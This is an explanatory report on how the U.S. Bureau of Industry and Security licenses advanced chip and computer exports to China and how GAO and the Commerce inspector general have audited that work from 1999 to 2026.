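# Government Accountability Office and Inspector General Audits of Export Licensing to China

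## How the United States licenses chip exports to China, and who audits it

The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced computer chips to China. A company must get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before shipping them there. BIS reviews the application with other departments, may attach limits to the license, and sometimes sends an officer to inspect the goods after delivery. Two bodies audit this work: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which serves Congress, and the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (Commerce OIG), an independent auditor inside the department.

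### The rules and the bureau

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out when an exporter needs a license. Most of the items it controls are "dual-use," which BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines as having civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. Advanced chips qualify because the processors that run commercial AI services could also help China develop AI-powered military systems, as GAO explained in *Export Controls* (2025). The State Department runs a separate system for items that are military by nature.

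Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS's Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a five-character code based on its type and technical specifications. Ordinary commercial goods generally need no license unless they are going to an embargoed country or to a prohibited user or use. Hong Kong counts as part of China for licensing purposes. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export."

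Some exports need a license because of who the buyer is. The Entity List is a public list of foreign companies, people and addresses that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is on it. Under the current BIS rule, an exporter needs a license to send a listed party any item specified in that party's entry, and almost none of the usual exceptions apply. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to add or remove.

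BIS divides its export control work between two offices. Export Administration writes the regulations, reviews applications and issues licenses. Export Enforcement investigates violations and checks on foreign buyers, and its special agents have full law enforcement powers. Analysts in Export Enforcement's Office of Enforcement Analysis also advise on license applications. According to Commerce OIG, they draw on public and government-held information about the parties.

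### How the chip rules changed

In October 2022 BIS imposed controls on certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by basing the controls on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Applications to send the controlled chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse them by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, introduced case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents if the exporter meets certain conditions. More powerful chips stayed under the presumption of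 denial.

In 2025 BIS required a license for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip built for the Chinese market, and then approved sales in August on terms that gave the U.S. government 15 percent of the proceeds. The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and also applies outside China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

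### One application, from filing to inspection

A U.S. company that wants to sell H200s to a cloud-computing firm in Shanghai files an application through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. The company names every party to the deal, describes the chips, gives their quantity and price, and states what the buyer will do with them. For H200s, it also submits certifications on matters such as supply to U.S. customers and security at the buyer's site. If it neither submits them nor commits to do so before export, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

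BIS registers an application by entering it in its electronic processing system. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the regulations that governs this stage, gives the government 90 calendar days from registration to resolve the application or refer it to the President. BIS has the first nine days to ask for missing information, confirm the item's classification, and either decide the case itself or send it to other agencies.

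A licensing officer in Export Administration reviews the application. Commerce OIG described the officer's steps in *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). The officer makes sure the application is complete, validates the name and address of each party, and compares the description of the chips with their control code. The officer also checks that the stated use matches how industry generally uses such an item, verifies that the buyer may receive the chips, and considers any recommendation from Export Enforcement. A senior licensing officer must review and approve the result. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2022, BIS's licensing officers decided 189,814 applications, of which 24,048 were for exports to China.

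The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types. BIS processes applications in CUESS, an unclassified system, and sends them to the reviewing agencies through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that wants a denial must state its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it sends no such recommendation in time, the regulations treat it as having no objection. When the agencies disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President.

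Before it decides, BIS can also order a pre-license check on the Shanghai firm to establish who the recipient is, whether it is reliable, and whether the application describes it truthfully. This is one of two kinds of end-use check. The International Trade Administration, Commerce's trade promotion agency, defines an end-use check as an on-site verification of whether a party to a transaction is a reliable recipient of U.S. items. If the firm or the Chinese government prevents the visit, BIS takes that into account in its decision. Time spent on a pre-license check or waiting for the applicant to answer questions generally does not count toward the 90-day limit, so an application can stay open for much longer than 90 days without breaching it.

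BIS can approve the application, deny it, or return it without action because it has errors or gaps. If BIS intends to deny the application, it must notify the company within five days of that decision, give the legal basis, and explain what changes, if any, might lead it to reconsider. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the company otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the company then has another 45 days to appeal.

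If BIS approves, the license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application and any accompanying letters of explanation. For physical goods such as chips, it also sets a maximum quantity and dollar value. It normally lasts four years, but BIS can revoke it without notice, even when a shipment is already on its way. BIS relies throughout on information from the applicant. A false or misleading statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue, but this has no practical effect until someone discovers the problem.

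A license may also carry conditions. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) defines a license condition as a requirement on the parties named in the license. A party that breaks one violates the regulations and may face administrative or criminal penalties. Riders, by contrast, are explanatory notes that impose no requirements. The number of conditions is a poor guide to how strict a license is. Until December 2014, BIS often added conditions such as "no military end use" or a ban on resale without permission. It then largely stopped, reasoning that a license already forbids whatever the application did not request. The conditions it still adds tend to be specific to the deal, such as a duty to report. The U.S. exporter must pass them on in writing to the buyer or any other party they bind.

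Before the H200s leave the country, an independent U.S. laboratory must confirm that their specifications match the application, and the exporter sends BIS the lab's certificate. The exporter can then ship, and must keep the license and shipping records.

The second kind of end-use check, a post-shipment verification, comes after delivery. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure. Export compliance specialists in Washington search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, and notify an export control officer when they want a visit. The officer, a BIS employee posted abroad, goes to the buyer's site to see whether the chips are there and whether the buyer is using them as it said it would. The specialist then recommends a rating to a supervisor. A "favorable" rating means that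 the buyer is complying fully with the license and the regulations, and no further action follows. BIS rates a check "unfavorable" when the officer finds signs of a violation, such as chips that have gone to another user. The rating is "unverified" when the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or could not be found. BIS records all of this in a case system called IMS-R.

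After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist must act, for example by referring the case to BIS's special agents for investigation or by adding the party to BIS's watch list, an internal list that subjects its future transactions to extra screening. A watch-listed company faces no new legal restriction, and its suppliers may not know that BIS has flagged it. The Entity List, by contrast, is public and restricts what exporters may lawfully send to the companies on it.

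Commerce OIG calls end-use checks the primary way BIS verifies that exported items have not been diverted, but most shipments are never visited. In fiscal year 2024, BIS approved 174 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong, against roughly 1.8 million exports. With so few visits, much depends on which shipments BIS chooses to check. The export total includes ordinary goods that need no license, so we can't use it to calculate the share of licensed chip shipments that BIS inspected.

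### The two auditors

GAO calls itself the "audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress." It is outside the departments it examines, which is useful because several of them share responsibility for export licensing. For its 2025 review of BIS, GAO interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, so it could compare BIS's account of a licensing dispute with those of the agencies that disagreed.

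Commerce OIG is part of the department it audits, but it has a legal mandate to conduct independent audits and investigations. According to its *FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), it must keep both the Secretary of Commerce and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems. Because it audits Commerce's own operations, it is better suited to detailed work on BIS's files, such as tracing a sample of licenses through CUESS or counting overdue cases in IMS-R, than to judging how the other departments handle their part of a review.

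Neither GAO nor Commerce OIG can order BIS to do anything. GAO addresses recommendations to the Secretary of Commerce, who may accept or reject them, and Congress can then use the findings when it writes laws or sets BIS's budget. Commerce OIG has some procedural leverage because a departmental order requires BIS to submit an action plan within 60 days of a final report, but BIS can still reject the recommendations. Commerce OIG's May 2026 *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, which concerned export controls on Russia and Belarus, made six recommendations, and BIS agreed to four. Commerce OIG counted one of the other two as already implemented and asked BIS to reconsider the last.

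## How an audit is requested, scoped and reported

An audit of BIS begins when Congress requires it by law, a member or committee of Congress asks GAO for it, or Commerce OIG decides to do it. A senator's request letter includes the senator's questions, which GAO may narrow before it starts, while Commerce OIG chooses its own questions.

### How audits begin

Under its 2017 protocols for dealing with Congress, GAO does mandated work first. A mandate is an instruction from Congress or one of its committees in a statute, a resolution or a committee report. GAO then takes requests from senior congressional leaders and from committee chairs and ranking members (who lead the minority party's side), followed by requests from individual members. Congress mandated a series of export control audits between 2000 and 2007. A current mandate, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, requires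 several reports on federal incentives for chip factories, but these do not cover export licensing.

A request starts with a letter to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. In December 2024, for example, Senators Welch and Wyden (2024) asked GAO how far U.S. export controls cover AI systems, citing both national security and human rights. In deciding whether to accept a request, GAO considers its legal authority, its staff and backlog, and whether another body, such as an inspector general, is already examining the matter. It generally decides within ten business days. The Comptroller General can also start work without a request, but GAO reserves only limited resources for this.

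Senators requested both of GAO's recent reports on BIS. Charles Schumer, Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney requested *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024. Schumer alone requested the June 2025 report on BIS's resources and its dealings with the reviewing agencies.

Commerce OIG can start an audit without a request. It described its September 2024 audit of license approvals as "self-initiated" and wrote that it had also initiated the June 2026 audit of post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. Its July 2024 memo announcing the second audit to BIS mentions no request from Congress. Congress does receive the results of such audits.

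| Date | Auditor | How it began | Question | Period examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2024 | Commerce OIG | Own initiative | Did BIS follow the regulations and its own procedures when it approved exports to China? | Oct. 2017 to Sept. 2022 |
| Dec. 2024 | GAO | Request from Senators Schumer, Hassan and Romney | How did BIS write and carry out the chip rules, and what did companies do to comply? | Rules of Oct. 2022 and Oct. 2023, with updates to Sept. 2024 |
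| June 2025 | GAO | Request from Senator Schumer | How did BIS's resources change, did it plan its workforce, and did it share information with the reviewing agencies? | Fiscal years 2013 to 2024 for funding and staff |
| May 2026 | Commerce OIG | Announcement by Commerce OIG in Sept. 2023 | What did BIS do to detect violations of the controls on Russia and Belarus? | Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 |
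| June 2026 | Commerce OIG | Own initiative | Did BIS carry out post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong on time and act on the results? | Fiscal years 2020 to 2024 |

Every period in the table ends before December 2025, when the latest round of AI chip approvals began. Audits also take a long time. Commerce OIG announced the Russia and Belarus audit in September 2023 and published it in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the period it covered had ended.

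### From objective to action plan

Auditors first set the objective, the question the audit will answer. At GAO, staff meet the requesting member's staff, generally within 20 business days of starting, to discuss what the member needs and by when. They then design the method, which typically takes about three months according to GAO's *The Report Process*, and confirm the agreed terms in a letter. GAO notifies the agency by letter and explains its questions and the data it needs at an opening meeting called an entrance conference.

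Commerce OIG also opens an audit with a memo and an entrance conference. In its July 2024 memo, Commerce OIG said it would assess the adequacy of BIS's actions to enforce export controls for China. It later narrowed the audit to post-shipment verifications and split the objective into two parts, one on how BIS monitors them and the other on how BIS selects them. The June 2026 report covers only the first part, and Commerce OIG said it would report separately if it had findings on the second. The report's broad conclusion about BIS's enforcement therefore depends on evidence about one part of that enforcement, and BIS raised this objection in its reply.

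Auditors then need criteria, the standards against which they judge what they find. For the licensing audit, Commerce OIG used the Export Administration Regulations and BIS's operating procedures for licensing officers. It used the April 2023 edition of those procedures, which is newer than every license in the sample and may differ from the version the officers had at the time. For its June 2025 report, GAO used criteria from outside BIS. It compared BIS's staffing plans with a workforce planning guide from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and compared BIS's information sharing with the federal standards for internal control, which GAO issues.

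The choice of criteria limits what an audit can find. An audit that tests only whether officers followed the procedures cannot show whether those procedures are strict enough to keep sensitive goods from China's military.

Auditors next decide how many records to examine. For the June 2026 audit, Commerce OIG examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, so there was no sampling error. For the licensing audit, it drew a random sample of 76 from 17,801 approved applications. It sampled applications for Hong Kong and those covering several countries at a higher rate, then weighted the results to correct for this. It chose the sample size to give estimates within 10 percentage points at 90 percent confidence.

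A sample of 76 is enough to detect a common problem but can easily miss a rare one. If 2 percent of the approvals had been faulty, a simple random sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in five. The sample also left out applications that BIS had denied or returned, so it could not reveal improper refusals.

For each of the 76, the auditors read the file in CUESS and interviewed the responsible licensing officer. Some of their tests relied on BIS's earlier work. For example, to confirm a buyer's name and address, they looked for a "party code," which BIS's Export Enforcement staff assign to a party after validating its details. A code is good evidence that BIS completed this step, but weaker evidence that the buyer was at that address.

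Because so much of the evidence comes from BIS's databases, auditors also test whether the data are reliable enough for their purpose. Commerce OIG ran electronic tests on the CUESS data for the licensing audit and on the IMS-R data for the June 2026 audit. It also interviewed officials who knew each system, and judged both sets of data sufficiently reliable. GAO compared BIS's budget and staffing figures with its published budget requests and resolved the differences with BIS officials. These tests can catch missing or inconsistent entries, but they are less useful for finding wrong entries that are complete and plausible.

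GAO can sue to obtain records that an agency withholds. The Comptroller General must first send the agency's head a written demand, which gives the agency 20 days to respond. If the agency still withholds the record, the Comptroller General reports the dispute to the President, Congress and others, and can sue in federal court after another 20 days. GAO (2019) describes this procedure in its protocols for dealing with agencies. The President or the budget director can block the lawsuit only by certifying that the record falls into certain protected categories and that releasing it to GAO would substantially impair the government's operations.

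After gathering evidence, GAO holds an exit conference with the agency to confirm the facts and then sends it a draft. The agency generally has between 7 and 30 days to comment. Commerce OIG's timetable can be looser. It sent BIS the draft of the China enforcement audit on February 2, 2026, and BIS replied on May 8. In 2024, BIS took four weeks to reply to the draft of the licensing audit.

Agency comments can change a report, mostly in small ways. In 2026 Commerce OIG corrected a sentence after BIS pointed out that its agents conduct law enforcement actions and do not merely support them. BIS also objected to the wording of the main finding, but Commerce OIG kept that wording. In 2024 BIS proposed several pages of edits, including a change from "approval process" to "review process." Commerce OIG rejected most of them because it considered its own wording appropriate, BIS had given no reason,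 or the change went beyond the scope of the audit. It printed BIS's reply in an appendix in both years.

The agency also checks the draft for sensitive information. GAO asks the agency for a written security review and does not itself decide what is classified. For the June 2026 audit, Commerce OIG blacked out some enforcement details at BIS's request. One table in the public version covers goods for which BIS had ordered verifications that never took place. It still shows the values and the number of checks but not the categories of goods, so an outside reader cannot tell whether any were advanced chips.

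GAO typically issues its report about 14 days after it receives comments. A requester may delay public release for up to 30 days, but mandated reports become public at once. If GAO makes recommendations, the agency must tell Congress and GAO within 180 days what it has done or plans to do. Commerce OIG asks for an action plan within 60 days. GAO tracks each recommendation in a public database until the agency carries it out or it stops being relevant. GAO still listed all four of its June 2025 recommendations as open in April 2026.

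### GAO's December 2024 report on the chip rules

GAO's report on the semiconductor rules, GAO-25-107386, shows how much a finished report can differ from the request. On January 23, 2024, Romney and Hassan (2024) wrote to the Comptroller General as the ranking member and chair of a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and spending. They asked GAO to study how well the October 2022 chip rule, as amended in October 2023, prevented China from acquiring advanced chips or developing the capacity to make them. The idea came from a 2023 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The senators listed five matters to cover and wanted the report by December 1, 2024.

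GAO conducted the audit from February to December and published its report on December 2. The audit covered the October 2022 rule and two rules from October 2023, one on advanced computing chips and the other on chipmaking equipment.

| What the senators asked | What GAO reported |
|---|---|
| Do the rules keep China from acquiring or making advanced chips? | No assessment |
| What progress has BIS made in implementing them, and what challenges has it met? | The steps BIS had taken and planned to take |
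| How well do U.S. agencies cooperate on enforcement? | Each agency's role, with no rating of their cooperation |
| How much do allies help to stop diversion and evasion? | U.S. outreach to allies, with little on what the allies did |
| How do allies use their own export controls? | Brief mentions, mainly in companies' complaints |
| Do companies struggle to comply, and is more action needed? | Ten kinds of difficulty and six kinds of BIS response, but no recommendations |

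On the central question, GAO wrote that it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives." It did not explain why it had dropped the question. GAO said at the time that it was preparing two more reports, one on enforcement and cooperation with foreign partners and the other on BIS's processes and resources, but it did not say that either would assess effectiveness. The December 2024 report is useful evidence of how BIS made and explained the rules, but not of whether they slowed China's chip industry.

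#### How BIS wrote the rules

BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the first rule in spring 2022. They drew on public comments BIS had collected in 2018 about emerging technologies and on information the National Security Council provided in January 2022. Energy Department specialists helped with the science. BIS also consulted a technical advisory committee of industry and government representatives about how to limit market disruption, and spoke to agency and company experts about where to set the technical thresholds. The Office of Management and Budget then circulated the draft rules to other departments for review.

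BIS issued all three as "interim final" rules, which let it enforce them before the public comment period had ended. It wanted to prevent Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips during the months of warning that an ordinary proposed rule would have given them. But companies had to obey the rules before they had been able to comment on them. BIS answered some comments on the 2022 rule in the October 2023 rules, and some comments on the 2023 rules in April 2024. It was still working through the rest in October 2024.

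#### The other agencies

BIS works on the rules with the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, all of which review proposed chip rules. The Treasury has no vote when it joins the committee that decides on the Entity List. Justice prosecutes criminal violations, and BIS can impose administrative penalties such as fines or the loss of a license.

Much depends on BIS after a chip has left the country. In GAO's breakdown of these roles, several departments can investigate a suspected violation, but only Commerce monitors compliance through end-use checks and audits. GAO compiled the breakdown from interviews and agency documents and did not follow individual cases to see whether the departments passed on information in time or acted on it.

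#### What companies found difficult

Companies told GAO and BIS that they had updated their compliance programs, hired outside lawyers, screened customers more carefully, and reported their own possible violations. Some stopped dealing with customers they thought might concern BIS. Others redesigned their chips to fall just below the thresholds. This is lawful, which is why compliance with a rule is a poor measure of its effect. BIS officials said companies were generally complying by submitting the required license applications. GAO reported this as the officials' view and did not estimate how many shipments broke the rules.

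To find out what made compliance difficult, GAO analyzed 145 public comments, using BIS's summaries of them. It also interviewed four semiconductor companies, one outside lawyer and two industry associations. It sorted the complaints into ten categories:

- the breadth of the rules
- their lack of clarity
- their complexity
- the cost of compliance
- too little consultation with industry
- too little coordination with other countries
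- too little time to prepare
- lost business
- lost competitiveness
- trouble in supply chains

Companies could not tell whether a particular appliance counted as a "computer," and two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. One company with a factory in China struggled to make sure its suppliers knew what they could still ship to it. The interviewees disagreed about which problem was worst. Two companies said that gaps in other countries' controls hurt equipment makers more than chip designers, because equipment makers have foreign competitors that may not face the same restrictions.

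GAO could use this method to list complaints, but not to measure how common each one was across the industry, because it chose interviewees for their involvement with the rules, and people who comment on a regulation tend to be those it affects. Companies also have a commercial interest in looser controls, though their complaints may still be true. Some commenters supported the rules' national security aims.

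#### How BIS responded

GAO grouped BIS's responses into six kinds: clarifying the rules, engaging with industry, publishing answers to common questions, changing licensing processes, revising the rules' text and asking for feedback. After the 2022 rule, for instance, BIS clarified that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers. It also simplified a calculation of chip performance that companies had found too complex. Some of the other responses are less convincing answers to companies' complaints. For example, GAO counted BIS's consultation of its advisory committee before publication, although companies were complaining that BIS had consulted too little beforehand.

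BIS also created three license exceptions, which let companies make certain exports without a license. One of them, Notified Advanced Computing, applies to some chips for China and other arms-embargoed destinations. The exporter notifies BIS, which has up to 25 days to say whether the shipment can go ahead without a license. BIS had received 66 applications for this exception since October 2023. Two of GAO's interviewees said BIS had approved none of theirs, so they had to apply for ordinary licenses. GAO did not report how many of the 66 applications BIS had approved.

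Some industry representatives acknowledged that BIS had improved over time, but they wanted it to answer questions faster, talk to companies earlier and go back to proposing rules before enforcing them. BIS officials told GAO they might keep using interim final rules.

GAO made no recommendations on these issues. Commerce and Justice sent only technical comments on the draft, and BIS had no corrective action to report to Congress.

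## Audits of computer and chipmaking-equipment exports to China, 1999 to 2008

Between 1999 and 2008, GAO and Commerce OIG examined how BIS controlled sales to China of high-performance computers and, later, chipmaking equipment. They found that BIS and the reviewing agencies generally handled applications reasonably well. They were more critical of how BIS checked, after approving a sale, where the goods were and who was using them. BIS could make these checks in China only with the Chinese government's permission.

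### The 1999 review of licensing

In August 1998 Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, asked six inspectors general to review export licensing and answer 14 questions. Commerce OIG's part of the work was *Improvements Are Needed to Meet the Export Licensing Requirements* (1999). BIS, then named the Bureau of Export Administration, was already under heavy scrutiny and had spent more than nine months supplying information to the Cox Committee, a House committee investigating security concerns about China.

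The auditors sampled records from several stages of the process. The samples covered exports to all countries, so most of the results are not specific to China.

| Stage | What the auditors examined |
|---|---|
| Applications BIS sent to other agencies | 179 from January to June 1998 |
| Applications BIS handled alone | 60 from the same months |
| Disputed applications | 26 of 266 that reached the first committee, and all 8 that reached the second |
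| Pre-license checks | 124 of 331 completed or canceled in fiscal year 1998 |
| Post-shipment verifications | 18 of 109 completed in fiscal year 1998 |
| Licenses that BIS was tracking for compliance | 39 of 406 in Export Administration's system, and 20 in Export Enforcement's |

The auditors had originally selected 166 pre-license checks, but BIS could at first find the files for only 124. It later produced documents for all but one.

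BIS sent 85 percent of applications to other agencies in fiscal year 1998, up from 53 percent earlier in the decade. Commerce OIG thought the interagency review and appeals system set up by a 1995 executive order worked reasonably well. But it concluded that six of the 60 applications BIS had handled alone should have gone to Defense or Energy. BIS maintained that it had made the correct decision every time.

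One of the six concerned a workstation for a laboratory in Israel. The other agencies had agreed to the sale on condition that the buyer did not use the machine for missile work. The buyer turned out to be a missile division, which could not accept that condition. BIS's licensing officer then narrowed the condition to cover only one category of missile use, without consulting the other agencies. This changed what the buyer was allowed to do, although BIS called it a clarification.

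In four other cases, Defense had agreed to a license only if a pre-license check on the buyer was favorable. BIS canceled the checks and issued the licenses without telling Defense that its condition could not be met. One buyer was in China, where BIS could not begin the check without an end-use certificate. The licensing officer noted an agreement with a Defense official to accept documents proving that the buyer existed, but BIS's system had no record that the documents had arrived. A senior Defense official told the auditors that the department might have reversed its position on the four licenses if it had known. BIS agreed to notify agencies of such cancellations.

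#### Intelligence about buyers

The CIA's Nonproliferation Center supplied intelligence on foreign buyers for only 45 percent of the applications completed in fiscal year 1998. The CIA had asked not to see the rest because they fell outside the center's mission or involved widely available goods. BIS allowed the center nine days per application, but in the auditors' sample the center took longer on about half of the 82 applications it received, and 25 applications for China and India took an average of 23 days. BIS's licensing officers complained of late, outdated and inconclusive reports. The center disagreed with most of these criticisms and said that BIS did not understand intelligence.

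The auditors also found that officers did not routinely consider what a country had gained from earlier sales. A series of exports that each look harmless can add up to a new military capability. Energy's laboratories made a limited assessment of this cumulative effect for nuclear goods, but no agency assessed it for all goods. Defense was required to assess the total effect of technology transfers every year but had not done so. BIS agreed that such assessments were desirable but said they were difficult, and it included money for them in its 2001 budget request.

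BIS rejected Commerce OIG's recommendation, first made in 1996, to screen every applicant and buyer against the Customs Service's enforcement database. It argued that Customs could send it the names of suspicious parties instead. Between October 1997 and February 1999, Customs sent BIS two diskettes. One was unreadable, and BIS had not loaded the other by June 1999.

#### License conditions

Of the 28 standard conditions BIS could attach to a license, only seven required the exporter to send BIS documents about shipments. BIS followed up on these seven poorly. Export Administration's tracking system held 125 licenses from fiscal years 1994 to 1996 that had expired without anyone asking the exporters whether they had shipped. The one employee responsible for the system had no written procedures, and this work counted for 10 of the 100 points in her performance plan.

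Export Enforcement tracked the condition that mattered most for inspections. It required the exporter to send in its shipping papers after the first shipment, which normally prompted BIS to order a post-shipment verification. Of the 192 licenses in this system, 66 had expired. BIS began contacting the exporters once the auditors pointed this out, and by March 1999 it had closed 57 of the cases:

- In 23, the exporter said it had shipped nothing.
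- In 19, the exporter had submitted its papers and BIS had started a verification.
- In 10, BIS could not reach the exporter and was preparing to refer the case to its agents.
- In 3, BIS had already referred the case.
- In 2, BIS had attached the condition by mistake.

At least three of the exporters with expired licenses were still receiving new ones. Most licensing officers could not see an exporter's compliance record. The auditors' evidence shows that BIS was failing to look for violations. They did not test how well exporters had obeyed their license conditions, so the evidence does not show how many violations there were.

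BIS agreed to improve its monitoring and described a new program to do so, but full implementation depended on funding. Commerce OIG replied that following up on conditions was one of BIS's core functions. BIS accepted most of the report's recommendations but complained that almost none included a cost estimate.

#### End-use checks

BIS had few people abroad, so Commerce's commercial officers at U.S. embassies, whose main job was promoting American exports, did most pre-license checks. They took an average of 50 days to complete or cancel a check, against a limit of 28. BIS's guidance required a visit to the buyer except in unusual circumstances, but in a sample of 90 checks by these officers, the auditors could confirm a visit in only 61.

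BIS also sent its own agents on inspection trips. They reported 311 checks in fiscal year 1998, but only 66 of these appeared in BIS's licensing system that October. The missing records included five unfavorable results, so a licensing officer could have approved another sale to one of those buyers without knowing about the problem. BIS later entered most of the missing records.

Checks were harder to carry out in China because its government could refuse them. It refused pre-license checks from late 1996 until May 1998. BIS requested ten in fiscal year 1997 and completed none. China allowed no post-shipment verifications until September 1998, three months after it accepted a framework for them at a summit. Chinese and U.S. officials then carried out six together, all with favorable results. Under the framework, however, the Chinese government still decided on each visit separately.

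U.S. officials could still make checks on their own in Hong Kong after its return to China in 1997. A BIS team made 13 verifications there in September 1998 and rated two unfavorable. Nearly every company it visited also had a facility in mainland China, which made diversion harder to rule out.

### The law that required a check on every fast computer

In November 1997 Congress made inspections compulsory for high-performance computers sold to "Tier 3" countries, under sections 1211 to 1215 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 (Public Law 105-85). Tier 3 consisted of 50 countries that the United States considered a proliferation or security risk, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia.

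The law measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping a machine of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to one of these countries. Commerce, the reviewing agencies and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. If none objected, the exporter could ship without a license; otherwise, the notice became a license application. In either case, the exporter had to report the shipment afterward, and BIS had to conduct a post-shipment verification on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS.

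Commerce OIG reported the results for fiscal year 1998, using BIS's first annual report to Congress under the law:

| Destination | Computers shipped | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other Tier 3 countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

BIS checked just over half of the computers that went to countries other than China. In China, paperwork and the Chinese government's general reluctance hindered its checks. China allowed a verification only if its trade ministry had issued an end-user certificate for the sale. Exporters had obtained these certificates only for licensed sales, and most of the computers had gone to China without a license. BIS later changed its rules to require a certificate for every high-performance computer sold there.

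All 104 completed checks were favorable, but this is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, partly because it excludes 13 cases in which BIS had learned that the original buyer had sold the computer. BIS listed these as pending until it could check the new owner. The auditors also doubted that a visit could establish what a computer was being used for. An inspector could confirm that the machine was in the right building, but would probably miss remote use over a network or a link to a more powerful machine.

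Commerce OIG called the requirement a questionable use of resources. Congress had provided no additional money for it, so BIS had to divert staff from shipments that worried it more. BIS also had to visit every buyer, regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had already visited. The burden was likely to grow because ordinary desktop computers were approaching the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. Commerce OIG advised BIS to ask Congress to relax the rule, and BIS agreed. Presidents could more easily adjust the separate threshold for requiring a license, and GAO noted in 2002 that they did so periodically as technology advanced.

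The auditors still considered end-use checks valuable but objected to checking every machine. The figures for China show that choosing computers more carefully would have solved only part of the problem, because BIS could not have inspected even a short list of high-risk computers there without the Chinese government's consent.

### GAO's 2002 report on chipmaking equipment

At the request of the senior minority member of the same Senate committee, GAO then reviewed exports of chipmaking equipment and related materials to China. In April 2002 it reported that China, which had been seven to ten years behind U.S. chip manufacturing in 1986, was now two years behind or less, and that much of the technology had come from abroad.

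The United States could not control this trade alone. It belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinate their export controls, but it was the only member that saw China's purchases of chipmaking equipment as a problem. The arrangement also has no rule against undercutting, so if the United States refused a license, another member could sell China the same machine.

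GAO concluded that the government lacked a "sound, well-documented basis" for its licensing decisions on China. Agencies had not established whether China could buy comparable equipment elsewhere or studied the cumulative effect of U.S. sales on national security. GAO recommended that Commerce and Defense assess both.

Six years later, GAO accepted that Commerce had met the purpose of the first recommendation without a formal assessment, by using information on foreign suppliers from industry advisers, public comments and past licenses. Neither department had studied the cumulative effect. In July 2008 Defense dropped the annual study requirement that Commerce OIG had mentioned in 1999. Defense had never completed a study under the requirement, which dated from the 1980s. GAO said the effect of chipmaking equipment exports on U.S. security "remains unclear."

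### The yearly reviews and the 2006 report on China

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, Congress also required the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to report each year until 2007 on whether export controls and counterintelligence measures were adequate to keep sensitive U.S. technology from countries and organizations of concern. The inspectors general had to consult the heads of the CIA and FBI.

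Under this mandate, Commerce OIG examined controls on China in its March 2006 report, *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened*. BIS had received 1,772 applications for China in fiscal year 2005, about a tenth of its total and up roughly 31 percent since 2001. The auditors found that the agencies coordinated adequately when they disagreed about an application, much as they had in 1999.

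Their most serious finding about license decisions was that the regulations gave the agencies no basis for refusing two licenses, even though every reviewing agency was worried that the goods might end up in military use. BIS had approved both because the goods did not meet the requirements for national security controls. Commerce OIG recommended that BIS consider a "catch-all" rule for goods that could contribute to conventional weapons but were not specifically controlled for national security reasons.

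BIS testified that month that it was already drafting such a rule, which would control exports that could contribute significantly to China's military modernization. It published the final rule in June 2007, after cutting the list of affected items from 47 to 31, partly in response to public comments. The rule required exporters to get a license for these items if they were for a military use in China.

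The 2006 review also found that BIS was using end-use checks in Hong Kong on goods that a buyer could have sent on to mainland China without a license, which left fewer checks for goods that would have needed one. Commerce OIG attributed this mainly to poor research before the checks and inadequate intelligence sharing, including between BIS's own agents and analysts. The checks therefore did little to reveal illegal diversion to the mainland, which was the main risk in Hong Kong.

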